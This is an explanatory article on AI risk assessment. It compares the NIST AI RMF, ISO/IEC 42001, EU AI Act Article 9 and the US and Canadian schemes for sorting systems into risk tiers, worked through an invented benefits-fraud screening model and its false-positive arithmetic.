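# AI risk assessment frameworks and how organisations build risk mitigation into AI projects

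## What an AI risk assessment is

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause. Assessors ask what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each harm would be, what would reduce it, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies and public bodies make these assessments before they buy or launch a system, and the more careful ones repeat them while the system is running. Some are legally required to do so, while others follow voluntary guidance or their own policy. The systems assessed range from small statistical models that score loan applications to chatbots and software agents built on large general-purpose models.

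Assessment is one part of risk management, which also includes how an organisation responds to the findings, such as by redesigning the system, adding checks, narrowing its use or dropping the project.

### An invented example: screening benefit applications

In this invented example, a benefits agency gets 100,000 applications a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It screens every application with a model trained on past cases to identify likely fraud. The model flags 800 of the fraudulent applications and 4,950 (5%) of the 99,000 honest ones. Each flag stops payment for six weeks.

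| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All applications | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 applications the model flags are fraudulent, or about 14%, even though it catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of honest applicants. The other 86% are false positives, which are honest applications flagged by mistake. Honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than an 80% detection rate among the frauds. An official who is told only those two rates may wrongly assume that a flagged applicant is probably cheating. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because the model classifies 94,850 applications correctly, almost 95%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 99%.

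The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. In a written answer of October 2026, the British government put benefit fraud at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in the financial year ending 2022 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The official statistics measure money overpaid, not the number of applications, so they are only loosely comparable with the invented 1%. But if 2.2% of the agency's applications were fraudulent and the model's error rates stayed the same, the model would flag 1,760 fraudulent applications and 4,890 honest ones. The share of flagged applications that were fraudulent would rise to about 26%, but nearly three honest people would still be flagged for each fraudulent one.

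The system's intended effect is to stop 800 fraudulent payments, but it also has the unintended effect of leaving 4,950 honest people without money they are owed for six weeks each, a total of 29,700 weeks of missed payments a year. A report on how well the model finds fraud could leave out this unintended effect.

Something similar happened in Britain, without any AI as far as press accounts show. The tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for families after data wrongly suggested that they had emigrated. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that HMRC had not adequately considered the impact on 23,000 families who wrongly lost the benefit, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026). HMRC was short of experienced staff and had removed a check against payroll tax records, which could have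 shown that a parent was still working in Britain. The auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

The harm from a false positive depends on what the organisation does with a flag. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. The department told the public that staff will make all the decisions, but critics worry about bias, transparency and stress for claimants, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The October written answer stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That can be consistent with the trial, because reviewing whether a claim is correct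 is a milder step than a fraud inquiry. The invented agency's approach is harsher than either, because a flag alone stops the payments.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write technical standards, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. With AI, a hazard is any feature of a system or its use that could lead to harm. The agency's system has at least two hazards. The model wrongly flags some honest people, and a flag cuts off payment without any further check.

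*Risk* is the chance that a harm occurs, combined with how serious it would be. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines it in almost the same words as the product-safety guide (European Commission, *Article 3*). ISO/IEC break the chance down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a harmful event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the damage. All 99,000 honest applicants are exposed to the agency's model and 4,950 of them lose payments, though those with savings may get through six weeks without lasting damage. On seriousness, OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, refers to European guidelines with four categories of severity, which depend partly on whether a person can recover from the injury. That test is useful here because someone who lost a tenancy in week five would not get it back when the agency repaid the money.

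The product-safety guide defines harm only as damage to people's health, property or the environment. AI guidance generally uses a broader definition. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes threats to civil liberties and rights, and recognises that communities and society as a whole can be harmed.

Managers often define risk differently. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a US government definition, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under this definition, the agency's main risk is failing to stop fraud. The harm to a family that cannot pay its rent counts only if the agency includes the family's welfare among its objectives. The two definitions can lead to quite different assessments of the same model, so it seems best to decide early whose losses count.

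A *mitigation* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less serious. *Inherent risk* is the risk before mitigation, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains afterwards. If the agency had a caseworker review each flag before stopping payment, the inherent risk would be the 4,950 wrongful stops and the residual risk would be the ones the caseworkers failed to catch. Usage varies between frameworks, however. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 frameworks and found that even "risk management" refers to different actions by different people.

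*Risk tolerance* is the amount of residual risk that an organisation has decided to accept. It is rarely zero. NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources, though it also wants development and use to stop where the risk is unacceptable. It lets organisations set their own tolerance within the limits of law and professional rules, whereas ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society". The difference matters for the benefits agency because the agency sets the tolerance while applicants bear most of the risk.

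The product-safety guide divides a risk assessment into two parts. Assessors first identify the hazards and estimate the risks, then judge whether those risks exceed the tolerable level. If they do, the designers reduce them and the assessors repeat the assessment. People who work on AI usually use the term more broadly, to include choosing mitigations.

Responsibility is often split between organisations. A *provider* develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses it. An agency that buys its model from a software company is a deployer. If it has the model built and puts it into service under its own name, the EU definitions make it a provider too. The split makes risks harder to assess because each organisation knows things the other does not. The software company may have measured the model's errors carefully without knowing that a flag will stop someone's income,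 while the agency knows what a flag does but may never have seen how the company measured the errors. NIST describes both gaps, noting that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system and that deployers may not realise their particular use carries risks the developer did not foresee.

### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If one rule is that applicants above a certain income get no payment, a tester can enter incomes above and below that limit and check whether the program applies the rule. A fraud detection model instead learns patterns from past cases, and the quality of those cases limits how well it can work.

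The cases may be a poor guide. NIST points out in an appendix to *AI RMF 1.0*, its full AI risk management framework, that the data may not represent the setting in which the system will operate, and that the true answer may be unavailable or may not exist. The benefits agency knows only about the fraud it has investigated and proved. If its staff used to concentrate on one type of household, the records will contain more proven fraud from that type, and the model may learn to flag such households in general. A tester who compares the model's output with the same records would not notice the problem.

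An AI system's behaviour also changes with its setting. Data can shift over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly" (NIST, *Executive Summary*, 2023), and the people who operate a system influence its effects. For example, a recession or a redesigned form could change what honest applications look like while the model stays the same.

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city trained it on historical data, used 15 data points, and had an employee check the cases, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register at Overheid.nl. Tests showed bias, and the city revised the model. Some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's page on a reporting project about the case. This is only one model in one city,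 but it suggests that good results before launch are weak evidence of what will happen afterwards, and that a pilot can expose a problem while it is still fairly easy to stop.

Finally, a system can fail more often for some groups than for others, and the average error rate will not show this. Suppose 20,000 of the agency's honest applicants belong to a group for which the model's false-positive rate is 10%, so 2,000 of them are wrongly flagged. The other 2,950 wrongful flags fall on the remaining 79,000 honest applicants, a rate of about 3.7%. The overall rate is still 5%, but people in the first group are more than two and a half times as likely to lose six weeks' money. The agency has to compare groups to find this out, and some public bodies have not done so. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it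 had never run code designed to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

People disagree about how much AI differs from other software. Before NIST published its framework, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) raised the question of whether AI poses fundamentally different risks from the digital systems that already run power plants. NIST accepts that the risks overlap a lot, for example in privacy and in the security of the underlying software and hardware. The child benefit case supports this, since bad data and a missing check were enough to cause the harm. An AI risk assessment adds to ordinary software testing and security review, and an organisation that uses it to replace them will miss familiar faults.

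### The stages of a project

An AI project passes through eight stages, though teams often go back to an earlier one when they find a problem.

| Stage | What the benefits agency does |
|---|---|
| Idea | States the problem and asks whether a model is a sensible way to deal with it |
| Purchase or design | Picks a supplier or draws up its own design, and decides what a flag will trigger |
| Data | Gathers past cases and checks whom they cover and how reliable they are |
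| Building | Trains the model and sets the score at which it flags an application |
| Testing | Measures errors, in total and by group, on cases the model has not seen |
| Launch | Puts the model into use, perhaps in a small pilot first |
| Operation | Watches for errors, complaints and changes in the applications |
| Retirement | Switches the model off, settles open cases and keeps the records that appeals need |

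NIST divides the work differently, into design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring, with testing throughout. It also recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it.

At the idea stage, the agency can still change almost anything, including whether to use a model at all, but its estimates are largely guesswork. By the testing stage, it has measured error rates, but it has probably also signed a contract and promised savings to a minister, which makes the project harder to change. This is one reason to assess the same system several times.

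### Where the practice came from

The basic method of AI risk assessment, like its vocabulary, comes from product safety. ISO/IEC ask designers to consider a product's whole life, from production to disposal, and to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

The practice of writing a study before making a decision came from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Privacy law later applied the idea to information systems, in the US E-Government Act of 2002 and then in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. An AI *impact assessment* is a similar written study, normally done before launch, of how a system could affect people and groups.

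Banks came to AI risk assessment through statistical models, which they relied on long before most organisations did. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. In 2011 it and the Federal Reserve published broader guidance on model risk. The regulators replaced both in April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers monitoring during use and validation, which includes checking whether a model is conceptually sound and comparing its output with actual outcomes. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They excluded generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks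 with some independence, because they consider both new and fast-changing.

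## What the main frameworks require

Organisations can usually assess an AI system using an existing method. NIST publishes a voluntary framework, ISO and IEC sell a standard that can lead to certification, and the European Union legally requires risk management for high-risk systems. Much of their content overlaps. They differ mainly in who has to follow them, whether the assessment covers an organisation or a single system, and whether anyone outside the organisation checks the work.

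### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its framework, the AI RMF, in January 2023 for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and 72 subcategories, each briefly stating something that should be in place. Organisations choose which subcategories to apply and how fully.

Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, roles, training and dealings with suppliers. Subcategory Govern 2.3 makes executive leaders responsible for decisions about AI risk. At the benefits agency, a named director would be responsible for decisions about the fraud model's risks and could not leave them to the data team.

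The assessment of a particular system starts with Map. The agency writes down what the model is for, who will use it, which laws apply, the setting it will work in and the team's assumptions. Map 5.1 calls for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, based on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. The agency would record that a wrongful flag costs an honest applicant six weeks' payment, and Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check would be obvious evidence to consult.

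Measure covers testing and monitoring. Under Measure 2.11 the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, which would show the agency if its model wrongly flags one group far more often than others. Under Measure 1.1 it also documents the risks it cannot or will not measure, a step that is easy to skip. The framework does not specify which tests to run. In August 2026 NIST released a draft method for deciding this, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). Its four stages help organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

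In the Manage function, the organisation uses the findings to make decisions. Under Manage 1.1, it determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. If it proceeds, the organisation ranks the risks and decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. Under Manage 2.1, it also considers workable alternatives that do not use AI. For the agency, one might be a simple check of applications against payroll records.

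NIST does not require a final document, but so many of its subcategories call for documentation that an organisation following most of them would produce a thick file of context, estimates, test results, decisions and the residual risks it is passing on to buyers and users. No one outside the organisation has to read that file. Measure 1.3 provides for internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both, but the organisation appoints them. One company could apply ten subcategories and another seventy, and both could claim to follow the framework. A customer could not tell which was which without seeing their files.

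NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through documents called profiles. The generative AI profile of July 2024 lists 12 risks, including confident false statements, leaks of personal data and help with making weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions linked to the subcategories. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a planned profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. The profile will point operators to specific practices to consider when they use AI, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page.

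The main framework is also under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST had not published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still stands. The instruction clearly affects Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish the context, and it may affect Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. Its effect on Measure 2.11, on bias, is less clear, because the instruction as NIST describes it does not mention bias. An agency could keep comparing error rates between groups whatever NIST decides, and discrimination law may give it reason to.

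### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records through which an organisation controls its AI work. It has the same structure as ISO's older standards for quality and information security, so a company already certified to either will find much of it familiar.

The organisation begins by defining the scope of the system, which might be the whole company or one product line. It also needs an AI policy, a set of objectives and criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Three clauses then deal with risk:

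- Under clause 6.1.2, on risk assessment, the organisation identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, estimates their likelihood and their consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and compares the results with its criteria. The method must be consistent enough for repeated assessments to be comparable.
- Under clause 6.1.3, on risk treatment, it picks measures and compares them with a list of controls in an annex, to see whether it has missed any. It explains which controls it has included or left out in a document called a statement of applicability. Management approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk.
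- Under clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, it studies what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society, and feeds the results back into the risk assessment.

Clause 6.1.4 requires an impact assessment that starts from the people affected, so that organisations do not assess risks only against their own objectives.

The organisation checks itself through internal audits and management reviews. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certification body, usually a private company, because ISO and IEC do not issue certificates. Its auditors review the documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

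A certificate is evidence that the management system met the standard, within its stated scope, at the time of the audit. It does not show that any particular model is accurate, safe or fair, because auditors examine how the organisation handles risk and do not usually retest its models. The benefits agency could stop 4,950 honest people's payments and still earn a certificate, provided it had assessed the harm, compared it with its own criteria and had managers accept the remaining risk. It should fail the audit if it had never done an impact assessment. A supplier's certificate therefore has some value to a buyer, but it makes sense to ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and the error rates as well.

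ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and adds lists of common AI objectives and sources of risk. It contains only recommendations, so organisations cannot be certified against it. An organisation might use it to design the process required by clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, since that clause sets conditions for the process but leaves the details open.

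### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management system throughout the system's life. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions by public authorities on benefits, so assume that the agency's model qualifies and that the agency, having put the model into service under its own name, is the provider. It would have to take four steps and repeat them as evidence came in:

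1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Wrongful flags belong here.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A caseworker might, for example, treat a flag as proof of fraud.
3. Evaluate any further risks that emerge from monitoring after launch. A run of successful appeals from one region would be a sign of trouble.
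4. Adopt measures aimed at the risks found in the first step.

Article 9 also sets an order for the measures, similar to the one product-safety engineers use. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. An agency that held a training session on false positives without first trying to reduce their number would be taking these steps in the wrong order. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable".

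The provider must test the system before launch against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, which an agency that pays benefits could not easily rule out.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a software company is the provider, it can improve the model and warn customers not to stop payments on a flag alone, but the agency decides whether to stop them. Other articles therefore give deployers their own duties, such as human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

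The provider describes its risk management in the system's technical documentation and signs a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. For most of the listed stand-alone uses, including benefits, the provider carries out this conformity assessment itself, so the Act, though binding, can involve less outside scrutiny before launch than a voluntary certificate does. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside assessment under product law. National regulators can later demand the documents and order corrections, but each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

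### The 2026 delay and the first European standard

Article 9 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which had proved hard to introduce on time. The date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

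The legislators gave two main reasons: the technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. They said these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates. The new dates do not depend on the remaining standards being ready, so providers could face the same problem again in 2027.

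A stand-alone system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds, in a note to that rule, that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That date is probably a final deadline for old systems and gives no extra time for new ones, because the original Act of 2024 set it in the same paragraph as the exemption for existing systems. The law firm Cooley, however, describes 2030 as a special extended deadline for public-sector systems in general. On the first reading, if the agency launched its model in November 2027, it would have until August 2030 to comply, unless it made significant changes sooner. If it launched in January 2028, it would have to comply from the first day.

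A less noticed change in the amendment could help the agency find unfair errors. To compare false-positive rates by ethnicity or disability, the agency needs data that European privacy law specially protects. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary, though Orrick points out that it does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

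The first of the late standards, EN 18286, came out in the summer of 2026. It sets out a quality management system for providers of AI systems, including documentation and control over the system's life. In October the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on the 14th, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Regulators presume that a provider who meets a harmonised standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

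EN 18286 supports Article 17, on quality management. Article 17 requires the provider's quality system to include the risk management that Article 9 describes, but the detailed standard on risk management was still in development in October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that EN 18286 "changes everything", which seems generous because, although a provider can now show that it is well organised, it still has no harmonised standard for judging whether its risk assessment is good enough.

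An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not fill the gap, because the EU has not adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Compliance may eventually become somewhat easier for companies that make regulated products, because the amendment requires the Commission to request unified standards that cover both the Act and existing product laws.

### Comparing the three

| | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, Article 9 |
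|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary, though a customer can insist on a certificate | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Unit assessed | The organisation, and whichever systems it chooses | The organisation's management system, within a stated scope | One AI system, throughout its life |
| External check | None required | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | Often none before launch; an outside body for some biometric systems and many products; regulators afterwards |

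An organisation that faces more than one of these frameworks can reuse work between them. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches its subcategories with clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs Map 5.1, on the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, with clause 6.1.2 on risk assessment, and Govern 2.3, on executive responsibility, with the clause on leadership. The agency could use the same estimate of wrongful flags for Map 5.1, clause 6.1.2 and Article 9.

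A match in the crosswalk means two passages deal with the same subject, but meeting one may not be enough to meet the other. For example, NIST matches Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, with two controls on assessing a system's effects on people and society. An organisation could study those effects without comparing error rates between groups. The table also contains small errors. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches, and clause 6.1.1 is titled "General" in most rows and "Objective" in one. The crosswalk is useful as an index, but anyone preparing for an audit should work from the standard itself.

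### What the frameworks leave to the user

An organisation following any of the three frameworks still has to choose its metrics, decide which groups to compare and settle what counts as reasonably foreseeable. The biggest choice is how much risk to accept. NIST's framework calls for the organisation to document its own risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and show that the residual risk does not exceed it (Measure 2.6). ISO/IEC 42001 similarly relies on criteria that the organisation sets. Article 9 requires residual risk to be acceptable but does not specify a level, and the provider makes the first judgement.

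Suppose one agency tolerates a false-positive rate of up to 5% and another tolerates up to 1%. Both buy the same model, which wrongly flags 4,950 of 99,000 honest applicants, or 5%. The first agency can launch it. The second can accept at most 990 wrongful flags, so it must improve the model, change what happens to flagged applicants or give up the project. Both agencies have followed the NIST framework correctly, even though applicants at the first are much worse off.

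An organisation's risk tolerance also affects how it assesses risk. Under Measure 1.3, organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An agency that readily tolerates wrongful flags may decide it has little need to consult the people it flags, even though they are the most likely to say its tolerance is too high.

There are good reasons for leaving the level open. The same framework covers film recommenders and systems that read X-rays, and no single limit would suit both. The harm from an error also depends on details that the framework's writers cannot know, such as whether a fraud flag stops a payment or only prompts a phone call. A limit set in 2023 might be too lax or too strict after a few years of technical progress. It is also doubtful that a technical institute has the authority to decide how many wrongly stopped payments a society should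 accept to catch fraud. Legislators can set such limits for each sector.

The main objection is that the organisation sets the limit while other people bear the harm. An honest applicant who misses the rent has no say in the tolerance. An organisation can also test first and choose its limit afterwards. If the agency measured a rate of 5% and then set a tolerance of 6%, its file would still look in order. And a statement that residual risk is "within tolerance" means little to an outsider who does not know the tolerance.

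The arguments for flexibility are convincing reasons not to set a single limit for all AI, but they are much weaker reasons to let each organisation choose its limit alone and in private. Publishing the tolerance would put little burden on the agency and would let applicants, auditors and politicians challenge it. Fixing it before the test results arrive would make it harder to adjust the limit to suit the model. Article 9 partly addresses this by requiring thresholds to be set in advance, but it does not require providers to publish them.

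The European standard on risk management could narrow the gap further by stating how providers should decide what is acceptable. That would give the committees that draft it considerable influence. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how standards bodies write the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had told her during her inquiry that it reviews each finished standard before publishing the reference that gives the standard legal effect.

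## Sorting systems by the scrutiny they need

A large organisation may use hundreds of AI systems, too many for its staff to study each one as closely as the benefits agency should study its fraud model. If every system needed the same full assessment, reviewers would have to rush, or a harmful system would wait behind a tool that summarises meetings. The organisation can avoid this by listing its systems and giving each a *risk tier*, a class that determines how much scrutiny the system gets.

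Someone has to assign a system's tier early, often before anyone has measured its error rate. A mistake can also go unnoticed, because a dangerous system in a low tier may never get the tests that would show it belongs in a higher one. The sorting rule therefore matters a great deal, and regulators have based theirs on a system's listed use, its effect on people, a questionnaire score, or a judgement about its consequences and autonomy.

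### Listing the systems

An organisation needs to know which AI systems it has before it can sort them. It often acquires AI without a formal project, for example when a supplier adds a feature to software that staff already use. A useful inventory records what each system does, who is responsible for it, who supplied it, what data it uses and what happens as a result of its output. The last item is easy to leave out, but the harm from a wrong output depends on it.

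The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires US federal agencies to update an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. They send the inventory to that office and publish a version online. The intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Department of Defense does not have to list individual uses.

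The definition of AI determines which systems go on the list. The memorandum's definition excludes no system for being too simple, but it does exclude software that only follows rules written by people. HMRC's faulty child benefit checks, which apparently involved no AI, might not have appeared in such an inventory. An organisation that wants to catch similar harm would do better to list every automated step that affects people, whether or not it counts as AI.

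Suppose the benefits agency's inventory lists two systems besides the fraud model. One uses a large language model to help staff draft letters. The other is a small program that follows fixed rules to send repayments to applicants' bank accounts.

### Sorting by listed use

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by what their providers intend them to do. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, imposes transparency duties on some others and leaves the rest largely alone. Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk uses in eight areas:

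- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The 2026 amendment delayed the duties for these systems but did not change what they require on risk management, data governance and human oversight in any of the eight areas, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned, so it can already apply to a chatbot that is not high-risk.

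Annex III's entries within each area are fairly specific. Under essential services, for example, it covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The agency's fraud model fits that description, but the writing assistant does not as long as it only helps with wording.

Under Article 6, a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that sorts incoming documents by type would plausibly qualify. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it before putting the system on the market.

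The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The fraud model almost certainly does that, so the agency could not claim the exemption even if a caseworker reviewed every flag.

A list is easy to apply, but it is only a rough guide to harm. If a second agency used the same model to choose which applicants to phone, its system would probably be high-risk too, although a wrong flag would waste only a few minutes of an applicant's time. Conversely, Annex III has no entry for software that private landlords use to choose tenants, though a wrong result could deny someone a home. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas if they are as risky as those already listed, but adding a ninth area would take new legislation.

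### Sorting by effect on people

The US federal government classifies AI systems by the decisions they influence. Under the budget office's memorandum, AI is *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on people's access to housing, credit, employment and government services, so a federal agency choosing tenants with AI would have to consider whether its system is high-impact.

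The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One includes decisions on benefits and the detection of fraud against government services. If the benefits agency were part of the US government, its model would clearly qualify as high-impact, because a flag is the only basis for stopping a payment.

An agency must test high-impact AI before launch, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. It must also take feedback from users and the public and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The memorandum requires none of these practices for other AI.

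Whether a system counts as high-impact therefore depends largely on the meaning of "principal basis", which the memorandum does not define. Suppose the benefits agency had a caseworker glance at each flag, and the caseworker nearly always agreed. The agency could argue that the caseworker's judgement was now the basis for stopping payment, even though almost as many honest applicants would lose money as before. The Office of Management and Budget partly anticipated this by stating that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But in a footnote it also accepted that AI can form part of a decision process in a listed category without being a principal basis for the decision.

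An official who wants to take a system out of a listed category must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse it at any time. The agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons. These safeguards are useful, but the drafting weakens them. AI in a listed category is presumed to be high-impact only if it "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency could conclude that its system was never in the category and needed no written explanation, though the memorandum's main text suggests otherwise.

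An agency can also run a pilot without following all the practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. The memorandum gives no figure for "limited". If the model's error rate stayed the same, a pilot covering a tenth of the benefits agency's applications would wrongly stop payments to about 495 honest people.

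### Sorting by questionnaire score

Canada uses a finer scale. Federal departments automating administrative decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The tool scores the answers and places the system in one of four levels.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
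|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. The tool deducts 15% from this score only if the project earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. It then expresses the result as a percentage of 169. Level I (little or no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75% and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

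Suppose the benefits agency's model gets 90 raw points. Without a deduction, its score is 90 ÷ 169, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. To earn the deduction, the agency needs 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which rounds up to 62. The deduction is 15% of 90, or 13.5 points, which leaves 76.5 points and lowers the score to 45%, in Level II.

| Mitigation points | Share of maximum | Score after any deduction | Percentage of 169 | Level |
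|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90 | 53% | III |
| 61 | 79% | 90 | 53% | III |
| 62 | 81% | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| 77 | 100% | 76.5 | 45% | II |

The directive behind the tool lets a Level II system make decisions without direct human involvement, but at Level III a person must make the final decision. The agency's staff could therefore have to decide all 5,750 flagged cases each year if its system is rated Level III. The type of peer review can also change with the level, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that departments may review Level III and IV assessments more often. At every level, departments must consult lawyers, test the system, monitor outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions.

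Earning the 62nd mitigation point could therefore remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. The first 61 points and the last 15 don't affect the score, so a department that wants a lower level has a strong reason to reach 62 but little scoring incentive to do more. Audit trails and privacy safeguards count towards mitigation, but neither would by itself reduce the 4,950 wrongful flags.

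The deduction changes the level of only some projects. At 110 raw points, the agency's model would drop from 65% to 55% and stay in Level III. By my reading of the brackets, and assuming the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage, only projects with 86 to 100 raw points can move from Level III to Level II this way.

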